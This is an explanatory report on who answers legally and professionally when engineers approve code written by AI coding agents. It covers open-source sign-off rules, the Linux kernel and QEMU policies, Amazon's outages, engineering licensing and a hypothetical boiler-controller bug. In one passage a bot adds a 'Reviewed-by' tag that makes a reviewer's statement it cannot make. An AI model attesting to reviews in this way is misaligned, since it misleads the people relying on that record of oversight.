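# Legal and professional accountability when an engineer approves agent-written code

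## How agent-written code is approved and who can be held to account

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step human direction. Software companies now leave much of their programming to these agents. Before a change reaches customers, a human engineer often approves it, or signs off, by recording under their own name that they accept it for use. If the code then injures someone or lets intruders in, someone other than the agent has to answer for it, because the agent is not a legal person and owns nothing.

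No single body of law covers these approvals. An approval may take only a few minutes, but its consequences differ under the software project's own rules, engineering licensing, negligence law, criminal law, EU product rules, US government purchasing rules and private contracts.

### From instruction to release

Programmers keep a product's code in a repository, which stores the current files and every earlier version. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes how a change now commonly enters a repository on GitHub, the largest site that hosts them. First, a developer writes an instruction in plain language. An instruction filed as a task in the project's tracker stays there with a name and a date, but one typed into a chat window may survive only in a session log on one laptop, and the approver may never see it.

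The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program to see what breaks, and edits again. It saves the work in commits, which are snapshots of the code with a message, a time and an author's name. The named author may have written none of the code. Some agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no public mark, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026). Others leave marks that *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses to find their work on GitHub: branch names that begin with "codex/" or "copilot/", a bot account for the agent Devin, and the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" for Claude Code.

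Automated tests run next. A test feeds the code a known input and compares the result with the expected one, and the test server stores a pass or a fail for that exact version. Some agents run further checks. Plushcap (2026), summarizing GitHub's announcements, reports that the Copilot coding agent reviews its own changes and scans them for security holes before a person looks at them. A pass is evidence only about the inputs tested. The programmer Seemann (2026) writes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that the most common mistake in test-driven work is leaving out a test. If the same agent wrote both the code and its tests, a case it overlooked in one is likely to be missing from the other.

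The agent then submits its commits as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the main version of the code. The approver works from the pull request's page, which shows the new lines against the old ones, a description (often also written by the agent), the test results and any comments. The approver can also open the rest of the repository or run the code, but the page does not require either. It does not normally show which approaches the agent tried and dropped, or how the code behaves on a physical device.

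Approving takes one click. The platform stores the reviewer's account name, the time and the version they accepted, but not which lines they read or whether they understood them. The project's own rules determine what an approval certifies beyond acceptance.

A merge adds the change to the main version, and the platform logs who merged it and when. Teams can set a repository to block merges that lack an approval, but Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* found a human reviewer on only 44% of 268 merged agent pull requests in significant public repositories. The sample is small and covers only public code. Commercial teams may well be stricter, as Daws (2026) reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that manual checks still decide what reaches production.

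Deployment puts the new version on the company's servers or, for a device, sends it out as an update. The deployment log records the version, the time and the account that started the release, often an automated one. If the logs are complete, an investigator can trace a faulty device back to a version, then to a pull request, and then to the person who approved it.

### How much code agents write

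Nobody has measured the agent-written share of code across the whole industry, and the published figures count different things. The broadest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own platform. More than 40% of the pull requests opened there in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. These numbered 110 million, about six times March's total. Rojas notes that GitHub treats the figure as a minimum because it includes only the agents that GitHub can detect. GitHub mentioned better models and wider use of agent tools but did not attribute the rise to any one cause, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026).

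Individual companies give higher numbers. Anthropic told investors that its Claude models wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company didn't define "contribution" or say how much of the code ships without human edits. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to its engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). By October, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the percentage was no longer a relevant measure, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

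Surveys of developers give lower figures. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47% from a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, in which 90% of developers used agents every week. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports that developers at more than 500 organisations put the AI-written share of their merged code at about 30% in the first quarter of 2026. Both figures are developers' guesses about their own work, and the DX figure predates the rise that GitHub saw between March and September. The visible share was lower still in widely used open-source code. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents were co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. This count misses any agent not credited as a co-author.

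For accountability, the number of pull requests matters more than the number of lines, because people approve pull requests. According to GitHub, about 87% of agents' pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data on 300 million work events at 718 firms. It found that agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so part of the gain did not result in finished software.

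One response is to stop reading agent-written code. Seemann quotes a July 2026 post in which Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, said he read none of the code his agents wrote and instead surrounded them with tests and quality checks. Martin has since stepped back from parts of that method. Seemann does not think the method is absurd, since human readers miss bugs too. But even if it produces fewer defects, some will remain, and a person may still be named on the release.

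### A hypothetical case: the boiler controller

In this invented example, a company starts selling an internet-connected boiler controller in Germany, in California and to a US federal agency in January 2027. In February a coding agent rewrites the over-temperature cut-off, the software that shuts down the burner when the water gets too hot. The change is 1,200 lines long and passes all tests. An employee without an engineering licence approves it after eleven minutes, a rate of about 109 lines a minute, and the company sends out the update. When a temperature sensor in one boiler later returns no value, the cut-off fails, and the overheated water scalds a tenant and damages the flat.

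A bug like this is easy to write. Suppose the program stops the burner whenever the reading is greater than 90 degrees, and stores a missing reading as "not a number", a special value that most programming languages provide. Checking whether that value is greater than 90 returns "false", so the program leaves the burner on. The tests would all pass if they used only real temperatures. A safer design would treat a missing reading as a reason to shut down.

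The controller's software has a second fault, which intruders use to send it commands. The case does not specify whether the flat is in Germany or California, so that the same injury can be used to discuss the law in both places.

### Five kinds of accountability

Several different things can happen to a person or a company after a failure like this one, and different bodies decide on them.

| Kind | Who imposes it | What it can cost | In the boiler case |
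|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A civil court, or the parties in a settlement | Money, which goes to whoever suffered the loss | The tenant can claim for the burns and the flat's owner for the damage |
| Regulatory penalty | A public authority | A fine to the state, or an order to fix or withdraw the product | An authority may act on the security fault even if it injured nobody |
| Professional discipline | A licensing board or professional body | A reprimand, or suspension or loss of a licence | The employee has no engineering licence to lose |
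| Criminal punishment | A criminal court, after a prosecution | A fine or prison | Prosecutors would need to prove an offence, and would look at how careless the approval was |
| Workplace sanction | The employer | A warning, a lost promotion or dismissal | The company can act even if nobody sues, within the limits of employment law |

One failure can lead to several of these at once, and settling one does not settle the others. For example, a regulator can still fine the company even if it pays the tenant in full.

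Claims for compensation rest mostly on three legal ideas. A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care and harm them by taking less care than the law expects of a reasonable person, or a reasonable professional, in the same position. That expected level of care is called the standard of care. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. For a product, the injured person typically has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so it applies only if an employee has committed a wrong. Under the nearest German equivalent, an employer can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with care.

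The eleven minutes of review are central evidence in a negligence claim but hardly matter in a strict liability claim, because a cut-off that ignores a dead sensor is just as defective after a week of review. Which standard should apply to makers of AI systems is still in dispute. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on them under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That may be less difficult than the obscurity of AI systems suggests. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software. A court could arguably do the same with a boiler that goes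 on heating with no temperature reading.

### Who may have to answer

The employer is the obvious target for a claim because it sold the controller, chose the agent, decided how much review a safety function gets, and usually has more money and insurance than anyone on its staff. EU product law calls such a company the manufacturer, which means whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name.

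The approving engineer is easier to identify than to collect damages from, so a tenant with a large claim gains little by suing the engineer if the employer can pay. But the engineer can still be punished, because a court can imprison a person and an employer can dismiss one. Seemann imagines an engineer who blames the language model for a bug, and a judge who replies that the court can sentence only the human who signed off. Seemann also cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which individual developers may have to take the blame, but that case involved deliberate cheating, so it is weak evidence about someone who approved a change too quickly. Dismissal seems more likely than prison, and Seemann expects that the person dismissed may be only a scapegoat.

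The maker of the coding agent has no contract with the tenant and did not decide to put this change into a boiler. But it trained the system that wrote the fault and can improve that system for every customer at once. In the Axios article, Lior says the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model when their own choices contribute to the harm. It is even harder to say which company should pay when a business builds its agent on a freely available model in someone else's cloud, a case the same article raises.

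Open-source developers whose code is reused have the least direct connection to the accident. The controller may depend on a free library, for instance one that reads the sensor, whose developer has never heard of the company. Open-source licences commonly offer the code "as is" and disclaim liability. The company accepted those terms when it used the library, but the tenant did not, so the disclaimer may not bar the tenant's claim. The tenant would still need a legal basis for holding the developer liable for what a manufacturer built with code the developer gave away.

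## Sign-off rules in open-source projects and companies

In many open-source projects, developers sign a change by ending the commit message with "Signed-off-by:" and their name and email address. The Linux Foundation's one-page *Developer Certificate of Origin* (DCO) defines this signature as a statement about where the code came from, although after an accident involving a free library it can look like a guarantee.

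### What the signature certifies

Linux, the operating-system kernel inside Android phones and most servers, adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin in 2004. The year before, the software company SCO had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. The project wanted a record of who had contributed what, and what right they had to contribute it.

The certificate has four clauses, and a signer relies on at least one of the first three:

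- Under clause (a), the signer created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence named in the file. An employee whose employer owns the copyright needs the employer's permission.
- Clause (b) covers work built on older code. The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, an open-source licence covers the older code and lets them submit a modified version.
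- Clause (c) is for people who pass code along. Someone else certified it and gave it to the signer directly, and the signer has not changed it.
- Clause (d) applies to everybody. The signer accepts that the contribution is public and that the project may keep a record of it indefinitely, including the signer's name.

A developer who signs the certificate does not promise that the code works. They could truthfully sign it for a boiler cut-off that never shuts the boiler down. The certificate also does not require the signer to have read the code.

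Agent-written code fits these clauses awkwardly. Clause (c) requires another person to have certified the code, and an agent is not a person. Clause (b) is hard to apply because a language model does not normally identify which code in its training data its output resembles. That leaves clause (a), which covers code created "in whole or in part by me". A developer who designed the change and edited the result can probably rely on that wording, but one who typed a one-sentence request has a weaker case.

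Linux has a separate tag for quality, "Reviewed-by". A reviewer who adds it states that they have carried out a technical review, are satisfied with the submitter's answers, and believe the change is worthwhile and free of serious known issues. The reviewer expressly does not warrant that the change will work as intended. Even this stronger statement is therefore only an opinion, and it covers only known problems.

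In May 2026 a bot put a Reviewed-by tag on a kernel patch, and the developer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected that a tool cannot make a reviewer's statement. Another developer asked where the rules forbade it. The reply, in the thread *Stop false review statements*, was that the tag's definition begins with "I" and calls the tag a statement of opinion, and a tool cannot be an "I" or hold opinions. This argument about wording leaves open whether the bot's review was any good. Kernel developers do use AI to look for faults. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that they run several leading models on each patch to weed out false findings and have a budget for using Meta's models.

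### The Linux kernel's policy on coding assistants

Linux's maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, reached a consensus on AI-assisted code at their 2025 summit. The written policy arrived with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

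The policy adds a duty to review that the DCO lacks, but it does not specify how thorough the review must be or how anyone would check that it took place.

The current version is more specific about agents that look for bugs. Such an agent should try to write a small program that triggers the bug, and should stop if the bug is not real. It must then write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it could not build or test. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself. These steps give a reviewer evidence to examine, which a signature alone does not provide.

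Even an expert's sign-off does not guarantee that code is correct. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, submitted ten patches to speed up cases where many processors read the same file at once. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests and also reviewed the code, under Torvalds's direction, while Torvalds ran the benchmarks. Because Torvalds had posted the patches for others to read, other developers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

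### The rule that contributors should name the tool

The 2026 policy also introduced an "Assisted-by" tag, which lasted about six months. It recorded the agent's name and the model version so that a maintainer could see that AI had helped and review the patch accordingly.

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened the kernel's "Assisted-by" tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the tag altogether, saying that many contributors did not use it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, saying that the tag was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintained.

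Both were partly right, but the evidence favoured Layton. A developer in the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* thread counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. By October the share had reached about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that actual use of AI was much higher. A missing tag did not show that a contributor had worked without AI, because some had never heard of the rule and others left the tag out on purpose.

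The maintainers decided to drop the requirement at their summit in Prague on 8 October, this time with Kroah-Hartman's support. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a project needs clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Torvalds replied that the project would not make rules against particular tools, and that he expected developers to understand what they were doing. The section on Assisted-by has since been removed from the policy.

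A separate kernel document on generated content still asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools, as a developer had pointed out on the Linux kernel mailing list in the summer. The maintainers also still want to know how a patch was made, but they want this explained in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether an agent wrote a defective piece of code. The complaint is partly fair. An investigator can look for the cover letter in the mailing list's archive, but unlike a tag or the human's sign-off, it is not attached to the code.

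Hiding the use of AI can harm a project more than using it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes how this happened at GZDoom, a free engine for the game Doom. When contributors found undisclosed AI-generated patches by a developer named Oelckers, he told them to feel free to fork the project, meaning to copy the code and continue without him, and most of them did.

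### What "full responsibility" can mean in law

A software project cannot create strict liability by publishing a policy, so Tom's Hardware is legally wrong to describe the kernel's policy as "strict human liability".

The Linux kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Section 11 disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, and section 12 disclaims liability for damages to the same extent. A contributor who takes full responsibility for a patch therefore also releases it under terms that deny responsibility for what it does.

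The two are consistent if the responsibility is owed to the other developers. The contributor has to answer reviewers' questions, fix what breaks, and not blame the tool. If they don't, maintainers can remove the change and refuse the next one. That is a serious penalty for someone whose job depends on getting code into Linux, but it doesn't compensate anyone injured because of the code.

The policy could still matter in court. If the code belonged to another company, a false certification under the DCO might help that company's case against the signer or the signer's employer. An injured person might point to the duty to review all AI-generated code as evidence of what careful developers do. The licence's disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows. German law, for example, does not let standard terms exclude liability for negligently injuring someone. Even so, the phrase "full responsibility"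 seems unlikely by itself to make a volunteer liable to a stranger. A licensed engineer's seal, by contrast, gets its legal force from statute.

### A project that bans AI-written code

QEMU, a free program that imitates one kind of computer on another, uses the same certificate as Linux but reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 it adopted a policy of declining any contribution it believed to contain or derive from AI-generated content. Contributors could still use AI to research a programming question or find bugs, as long as none of its output went into the patch.

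QEMU based its rule on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which requires signers to know the copyright and licence status of what they submit. Its developers thought the law on AI output was too unsettled for anyone to know that. Linux leaves this risk with the person who signs, but QEMU refused to let contributors take it because the whole project would have to deal with the consequences if a contributor was wrong.

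Agent-written code might reproduce someone else's copyrighted code, or it might have no copyright protection at all. The US Copyright Office does not protect purely AI-generated material and expects applicants to identify it. The LPAR post argues that the GPL therefore becomes unenforceable if no one can tell which parts of Linux an agent wrote, and that companies can then make the code proprietary. This overstates the risk, because the millions of lines that people wrote before coding agents existed are still protected, but the concern is more reasonable for new code.

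Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. Like the Assisted-by tag, a ban depends on contributors being honest about their tools, and a dishonest one can submit agent-written code under an ordinary sign-off. If that is discovered, the ban makes clear that the contributor broke the rules.

Neither policy depends much on whether the code is safe. QEMU's ban would have excluded a cut-off written by an agent even if it was correct, but not a faulty one written by hand.

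### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Companies own the code their employees write, so they worry less about the right to submit it than about whether it will break something. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One left customers unable to check out or view prices or their account details for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the press reports and the company's reply.

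The Financial Times saw two versions of an Amazon document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that line before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its online store. The press also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, and a 90-day requirement that two people review changes to about 335 critical systems.

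Amazon denied much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its original claims.

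The accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an "AI-assisted" change without using any AI-written code, so the deleted line and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. Similarly, a rule that two people must review every change to a critical system applies to all engineers, not specifically to those who use AI. But Amazon flatly contradicts the report that senior engineers had to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon has the incident records but also a reason to protect its AI business, while the line in the draft records a manager's suspicion, not the result of an investigation. This evidence does not establish that agent-written code took the site down. Treadwell's note is better evidence that Amazon's managers thought their safeguards were incomplete.

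A rule that a senior engineer must approve "AI-assisted" changes depends on someone declaring that AI assisted, and Linux's experience with its tag suggests that many people will not. The engineer who trusted the wiki advice might not have thought there was anything to declare. A two-reviewer rule for listed systems avoids this problem because it applies no matter who or what wrote the change, but it also slows down harmless changes.

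### Shipping code that nobody has read

Some developers, by contrast, have stopped reading the code their agents write. Robert C. Martin, whose July 2026 statement was discussed earlier, said that reading everything would lose the speed that makes agents worth using. In the post, as quoted by Seemann, Martin relied on "extreme constraints" and was very confident in code that passed them.

The constraints included unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, and Gherkin tests, which describe the intended behaviour in structured plain language. Martin also measured coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and used mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small damaging changes to the program to see whether the tests fail. If the tool changes "greater than" to "less than" and every test still passes, the tests are too weak.

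These checks could all miss the boiler fault, even though many human-written programs would fail them. A single test with a temperature of 95 degrees runs the line that compares the reading with 90, so that line counts as covered. Mutation testing would alter the comparison, and the tests would fail. But the program lacks a check for a missing reading, and a mutation tool cannot alter a check that nobody wrote. The fault would show up if someone wrote a test for a dead sensor or asked an agent to list the ways a sensor can fail.

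Seemann gives no details of Martin's later retreat, so it is not evidence that the method failed. Seemann himself has moved in the other direction. He used to be sceptical of having agents test and review one another's work, but now sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models, though he does not claim that anyone has achieved this. He compares such a process to self-driving cars, which need only be better than human drivers.

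Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible. Seemann expects software developers to "play the odds", as people do under such an arrangement, and sign for releases they have not read, because most releases cause no serious harm.

It is hard to tell how many developers already read agent-written code before approving it. In Amplifying's sample of public projects, fewer than half of the merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer, but the developer who instructed the agent may have read the code without leaving a record. The DCO allows a person to sign code they haven't read, but the kernel's policy doesn't, so a contributor who used Martin's method there would break the rules even if the patch had no defects.

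### What the approval proves in the boiler case

If the boiler company had copied its rules from Linux, the employee's sign-off would have certified that the company had the right to use the 1,200 lines. Nobody disputes that right, and certifying it does not help the tenant. By adding a Reviewed-by tag, the employee would also have stated that the change had no known serious issues. That would have been true, because nobody at the company knew what the cut-off did when a reading was missing. Under Amazon's reported two-reviewer rule, a second person would have seen the same page and the same passing tests, and could also have asked about the sensor.

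The ordinary approval the company used does not record how the employee spent the eleven minutes. The employee may have followed the agent's work all morning and needed only a last look, or may have spent ten of those minutes on the phone.

A comment would be better evidence of a real review than the approval is. If the employee had asked "what happens when the sensor returns nothing?", the comment would show that they had thought about the danger, but it would also count against them if they then approved the change without an answer. In this case the employee only clicked "approve", so a court would have to judge the review from how long it took, the size of the change and what the employee remembers.

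The company's rules are also part of the record. If they let one employee approve a change to a safety function alone, with no list of failures to check, that employee may have followed the rules exactly. The approval would still carry only the employee's name, although managers decided that one approver was enough.

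## Licensed engineers and the duty of responsible charge

A licensed engineer who seals a document, such as the drawings for a bridge, takes personal professional responsibility for it. An ordinary software approval does not create this duty. The seal is a stamp or its electronic equivalent, and state law controls who may use one. An engineer who seals work without properly supervising it can lose the right to practise, even if nothing fails.

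### Licence, seal and discipline

Each US state licenses engineers through its own board. Board members judge applicants and complaints, and according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), they typically have technical knowledge of the fields they oversee. Applicants normally need an engineering degree, some years of experience and passing scores on national examinations. A South Carolina bill would have dropped the degree requirement, and NSPE reports that engineers in the state objected. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES, 2025), whose members are 69 licensing boards, provides the examinations and publishes a model law that states can adopt.

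Licensed engineers must be competent in the particular field of any job they take on, so a bridge designer who knows nothing about burners should not seal a burner design. To seal a design, they must also have been in responsible charge of the work. The NCEES model law, as quoted by NSPE, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

North Carolina's rule, summarised in the slides of *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), requires the engineer to know the work fully, understand its limits and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The engineer must also have the power to change or reject the work, both while it is under way and at the end. A rushed approval of an agent's pull request looks much like plan stamping, an old abuse that violates this rule. In plan stamping, a licensed engineer seals an unlicensed designer's finished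 drawings for a fee after a quick look.

Enforcement usually starts with a complaint from a client, a colleague or a member of the public. The board collects records and decides whether the evidence justifies a hearing. It can act even if nobody was hurt. A board can typically reprimand or fine the engineer, put them on probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. In North Carolina it can also restrict the kind of work they do, order further education or make them retake an examination.

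A board can usually act against an unlicensed person only if that person was practising engineering unlawfully. In Florida the fine is $5,000 a count. Raybon, who directs the state's engineering board, describes a 2026 bill that would raise it in steps to $25,000 for a fifth violation. Injured people have to seek compensation separately, through a malpractice claim.

### A careful check and a cursory one

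The best-known ethics opinion on sealing AI-drafted work is NSPE's Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had two jobs for one client: a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site that A had been observing for over a year, and plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. A was a strong engineer but a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to check A's drafts had retired. A used AI for both jobs, including a drafting tool that A had never tried.

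For the report, A entered the client's information, refined the prompts a few times and received a draft. A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, adjusted some wording and sealed the draft. For the plans, A entered the client's information again and used the tool to generate layouts and technical specifications. A gave them only a cursory review and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the plans lacked safety features that local regulations required.

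NSPE's Board of Ethical Review found the work on the report partly ethical. A's checking was thorough enough to keep the report under A's direction and control, and the board compared it to how A would have checked an engineering intern's draft. But A had put confidential client information into an open AI tool without permission and had not cited technical sources. On the plans, the board objected that A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them, which broke licensing law and therefore the society's code. It did not object to the use of AI as such. A was competent to do the work properly but had skipped the necessary steps.

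The opinion is less clear on whether A should have told the client about the AI. The board reasoned that AI had shaped both documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure. But it concluded that A had no duty to disclose unless the contract required it, and it only encouraged openness.

For both jobs, A supplied information and prompted a tool in much the same way, and the acceptable draft differed from the unacceptable one mainly in how A checked it afterwards. The more important difficulty is that the board also quoted NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which checking afterwards is not enough on its own. A's year of observing the site may have counted as involvement in the report, but the board did not rely on it. The case is therefore good authority that a cursory review is inadequate, but weaker authority that a thorough review of finished work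 can never be enough.

NSPE is a voluntary society and cannot take away anyone's licence. Its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that the opinions are not legal advice and that engineers must check the law that applies to them.

### What the licensing bodies require

In 2025, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. Under the statement, licensed professionals remain ultimately responsible for decisions, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must independently check its output before using it. They should also be able to document the methods, data and assumptions behind a result. The statement's section on responsible charge does not settle whether an engineer must be involved before the AI produces its output.

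The statement is not binding by itself, and NCEES asks its member boards to write their own guidelines or rules. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that the state had not adopted it into law or rule. The board still thought the guidance was worth reading because AI tools were producing noticeably more plans and technical analyses across the country.

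The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors went further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025). An engineer must take part in reviewing work in progress as well as the final product, control the data that goes into the AI, and keep records of inputs and outputs. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program, but does not have to actually do so. An engineer who has an agent write the code for a boiler cut-off because they cannot program would not meet this requirement.

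The binding text in North Carolina is an older administrative rule that forbids engineers from sealing work unless they were in responsible charge of it. The board's guidelines explain how it thinks the rule applies to AI. A disciplinary charge would have to be based on the rule, but the board that wrote the guidelines would also hear the case against an engineer who ignored them.

PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, warns in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers who don't follow the guideline could face discipline, and that they cannot defend themselves by blaming the software. If someone complains, the regulator's committee will look for evidence of checking. Engineers usually cannot inspect a commercial language model's training data, so PEGNL expects more human review to compensate. It also wants engineers to test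 a tool on problems with known answers and look for unusual inputs that make it fail.

MGM Law's *Release of Engineers and Geoscientists of British Columbia Practice Advisory* (2025) summarises the province's advice that an engineer who delegates work must apply the same standard of care to a subordinate's AI output as if they had used the tool themselves.

### Whether approving a finished change is enough

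NSPE defines an engineer in responsible charge as one who is active "from conception to completion" and either makes the engineering decisions or supervises the people who make them. Someone who reviews documents after they are prepared, with no involvement in the design and development, does not meet the definition. An approver who first sees a change when the pull request arrives is in the same position, because they can reject the work but had no part in shaping it.

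The best reply is that an engineer who writes the specification and directs the agent is involved in the design. That engineer has made the important engineering decisions: what the software must do, which limits it must stay within and how it should behave when a part fails. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, compares this role to that of architects, who may stamp plans for a building without having laid a brick. In this comparison, coding agents take the place of the carpenters.

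NSPE's own cases give this reply some support. In 1990 its ethics board allowed engineers to seal documents that other engineers had prepared with computer drafting tools, provided the sealing engineer directed and controlled the work. In Case 24-02 the board compared using AI to directing an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, makes sure to understand the result, and accepts it only when satisfied that it meets professional standards.

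The reply is persuasive for an engineer who does all this. A one-sentence request to "rewrite the over-temperature cut-off" would not qualify, because it leaves the agent to decide what a missing temperature reading means. No engineer has then made that decision, and the approver may not know it was needed. A human intern might have asked. An engineer can partly make up for this by having the agent write a plan that states its assumptions, and by approving that plan before the agent writes any code.

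Understanding the result is harder to combine with the speed of agents. Seemann discusses Robert C. Martin's method of constraining agents with tests and not reading their code. Martin certainly set limits on the work, but it is difficult to see how an engineer could have full professional knowledge of code they have never looked at.

Structural engineers do not read the source code of the programs that calculate their loads. They can test such a program thoroughly and then rely on it because it normally gives the same answer each time to the same question. Many AI systems, by contrast, are probabilistic and can produce plausible output with errors in it, as the European engineers' federation points out in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues). A coding agent also writes a new program for each task, so good results on earlier tasks are a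 reason to trust the agent more but do not validate the program it has just written.

The duty also falls on someone other than the person software teams usually ask to approve. Many teams want an approver who did not instruct the agent, because a fresh reader may notice what the developer missed. But however carefully that reader reviews the code, they could not be in responsible charge, as a developer who wrote the specification and followed the work could be. In an engineering firm, one engineer can seal the work and another can check it. Cortis and colleagues recommend independent review for high-risk uses of AI, while insisting that the engineer who signs off cannot delegate that responsibility to a tool. A software company that wanted its approvals to mean responsible charge would need a signature from whoever directed the agent, with independent review as a separate step.

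Neither NCEES nor the North Carolina board mentions coding agents in its guidance. A board hearing a case about agent-written code would have to apply rules written mostly for drawings and reports. It could reasonably find that an engineer who had specified, followed and understood the agent's work was in responsible charge. But it would have to abandon the rule against plan stamping to find the same of an engineer who had only approved the work.

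### Why US licences rarely reach software

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, but no national software examination existed until 2013. NSPE, two engineering bodies from the computing field and the Texas board were behind the examination and had promoted software licensing since 2007, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). When NCEES announced that it would end the examination after April 2019, it reported that only 81 candidates had sat it in its first five years and that 19 had registered for April 2018. In April 2017, the software examination had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering.

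Tim Miller, the council's director of examinations, gave NSPE two explanations for the low numbers. Software graduates were not taking the earlier examination on engineering fundamentals, so they were unlikely to go on to the professional one. People also had little reason to sit an examination in software engineering if boards did not regulate it. The numbers are therefore weak evidence that software is unsuited to licensing. They were low mainly because developers could do the same work for the same pay without a licence.

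Even if the examination had been popular, licensing would not have covered most product software, because many states let manufacturers' employees design the company's products without a licence. California's version of this industrial exemption covers the engineering work that manufacturers and other industrial companies do on their own products, systems and services, except civil engineering. The usual justification is that the company is liable for a defective product anyway, whereas a client who hires an independent engineer depends on that person's competence.

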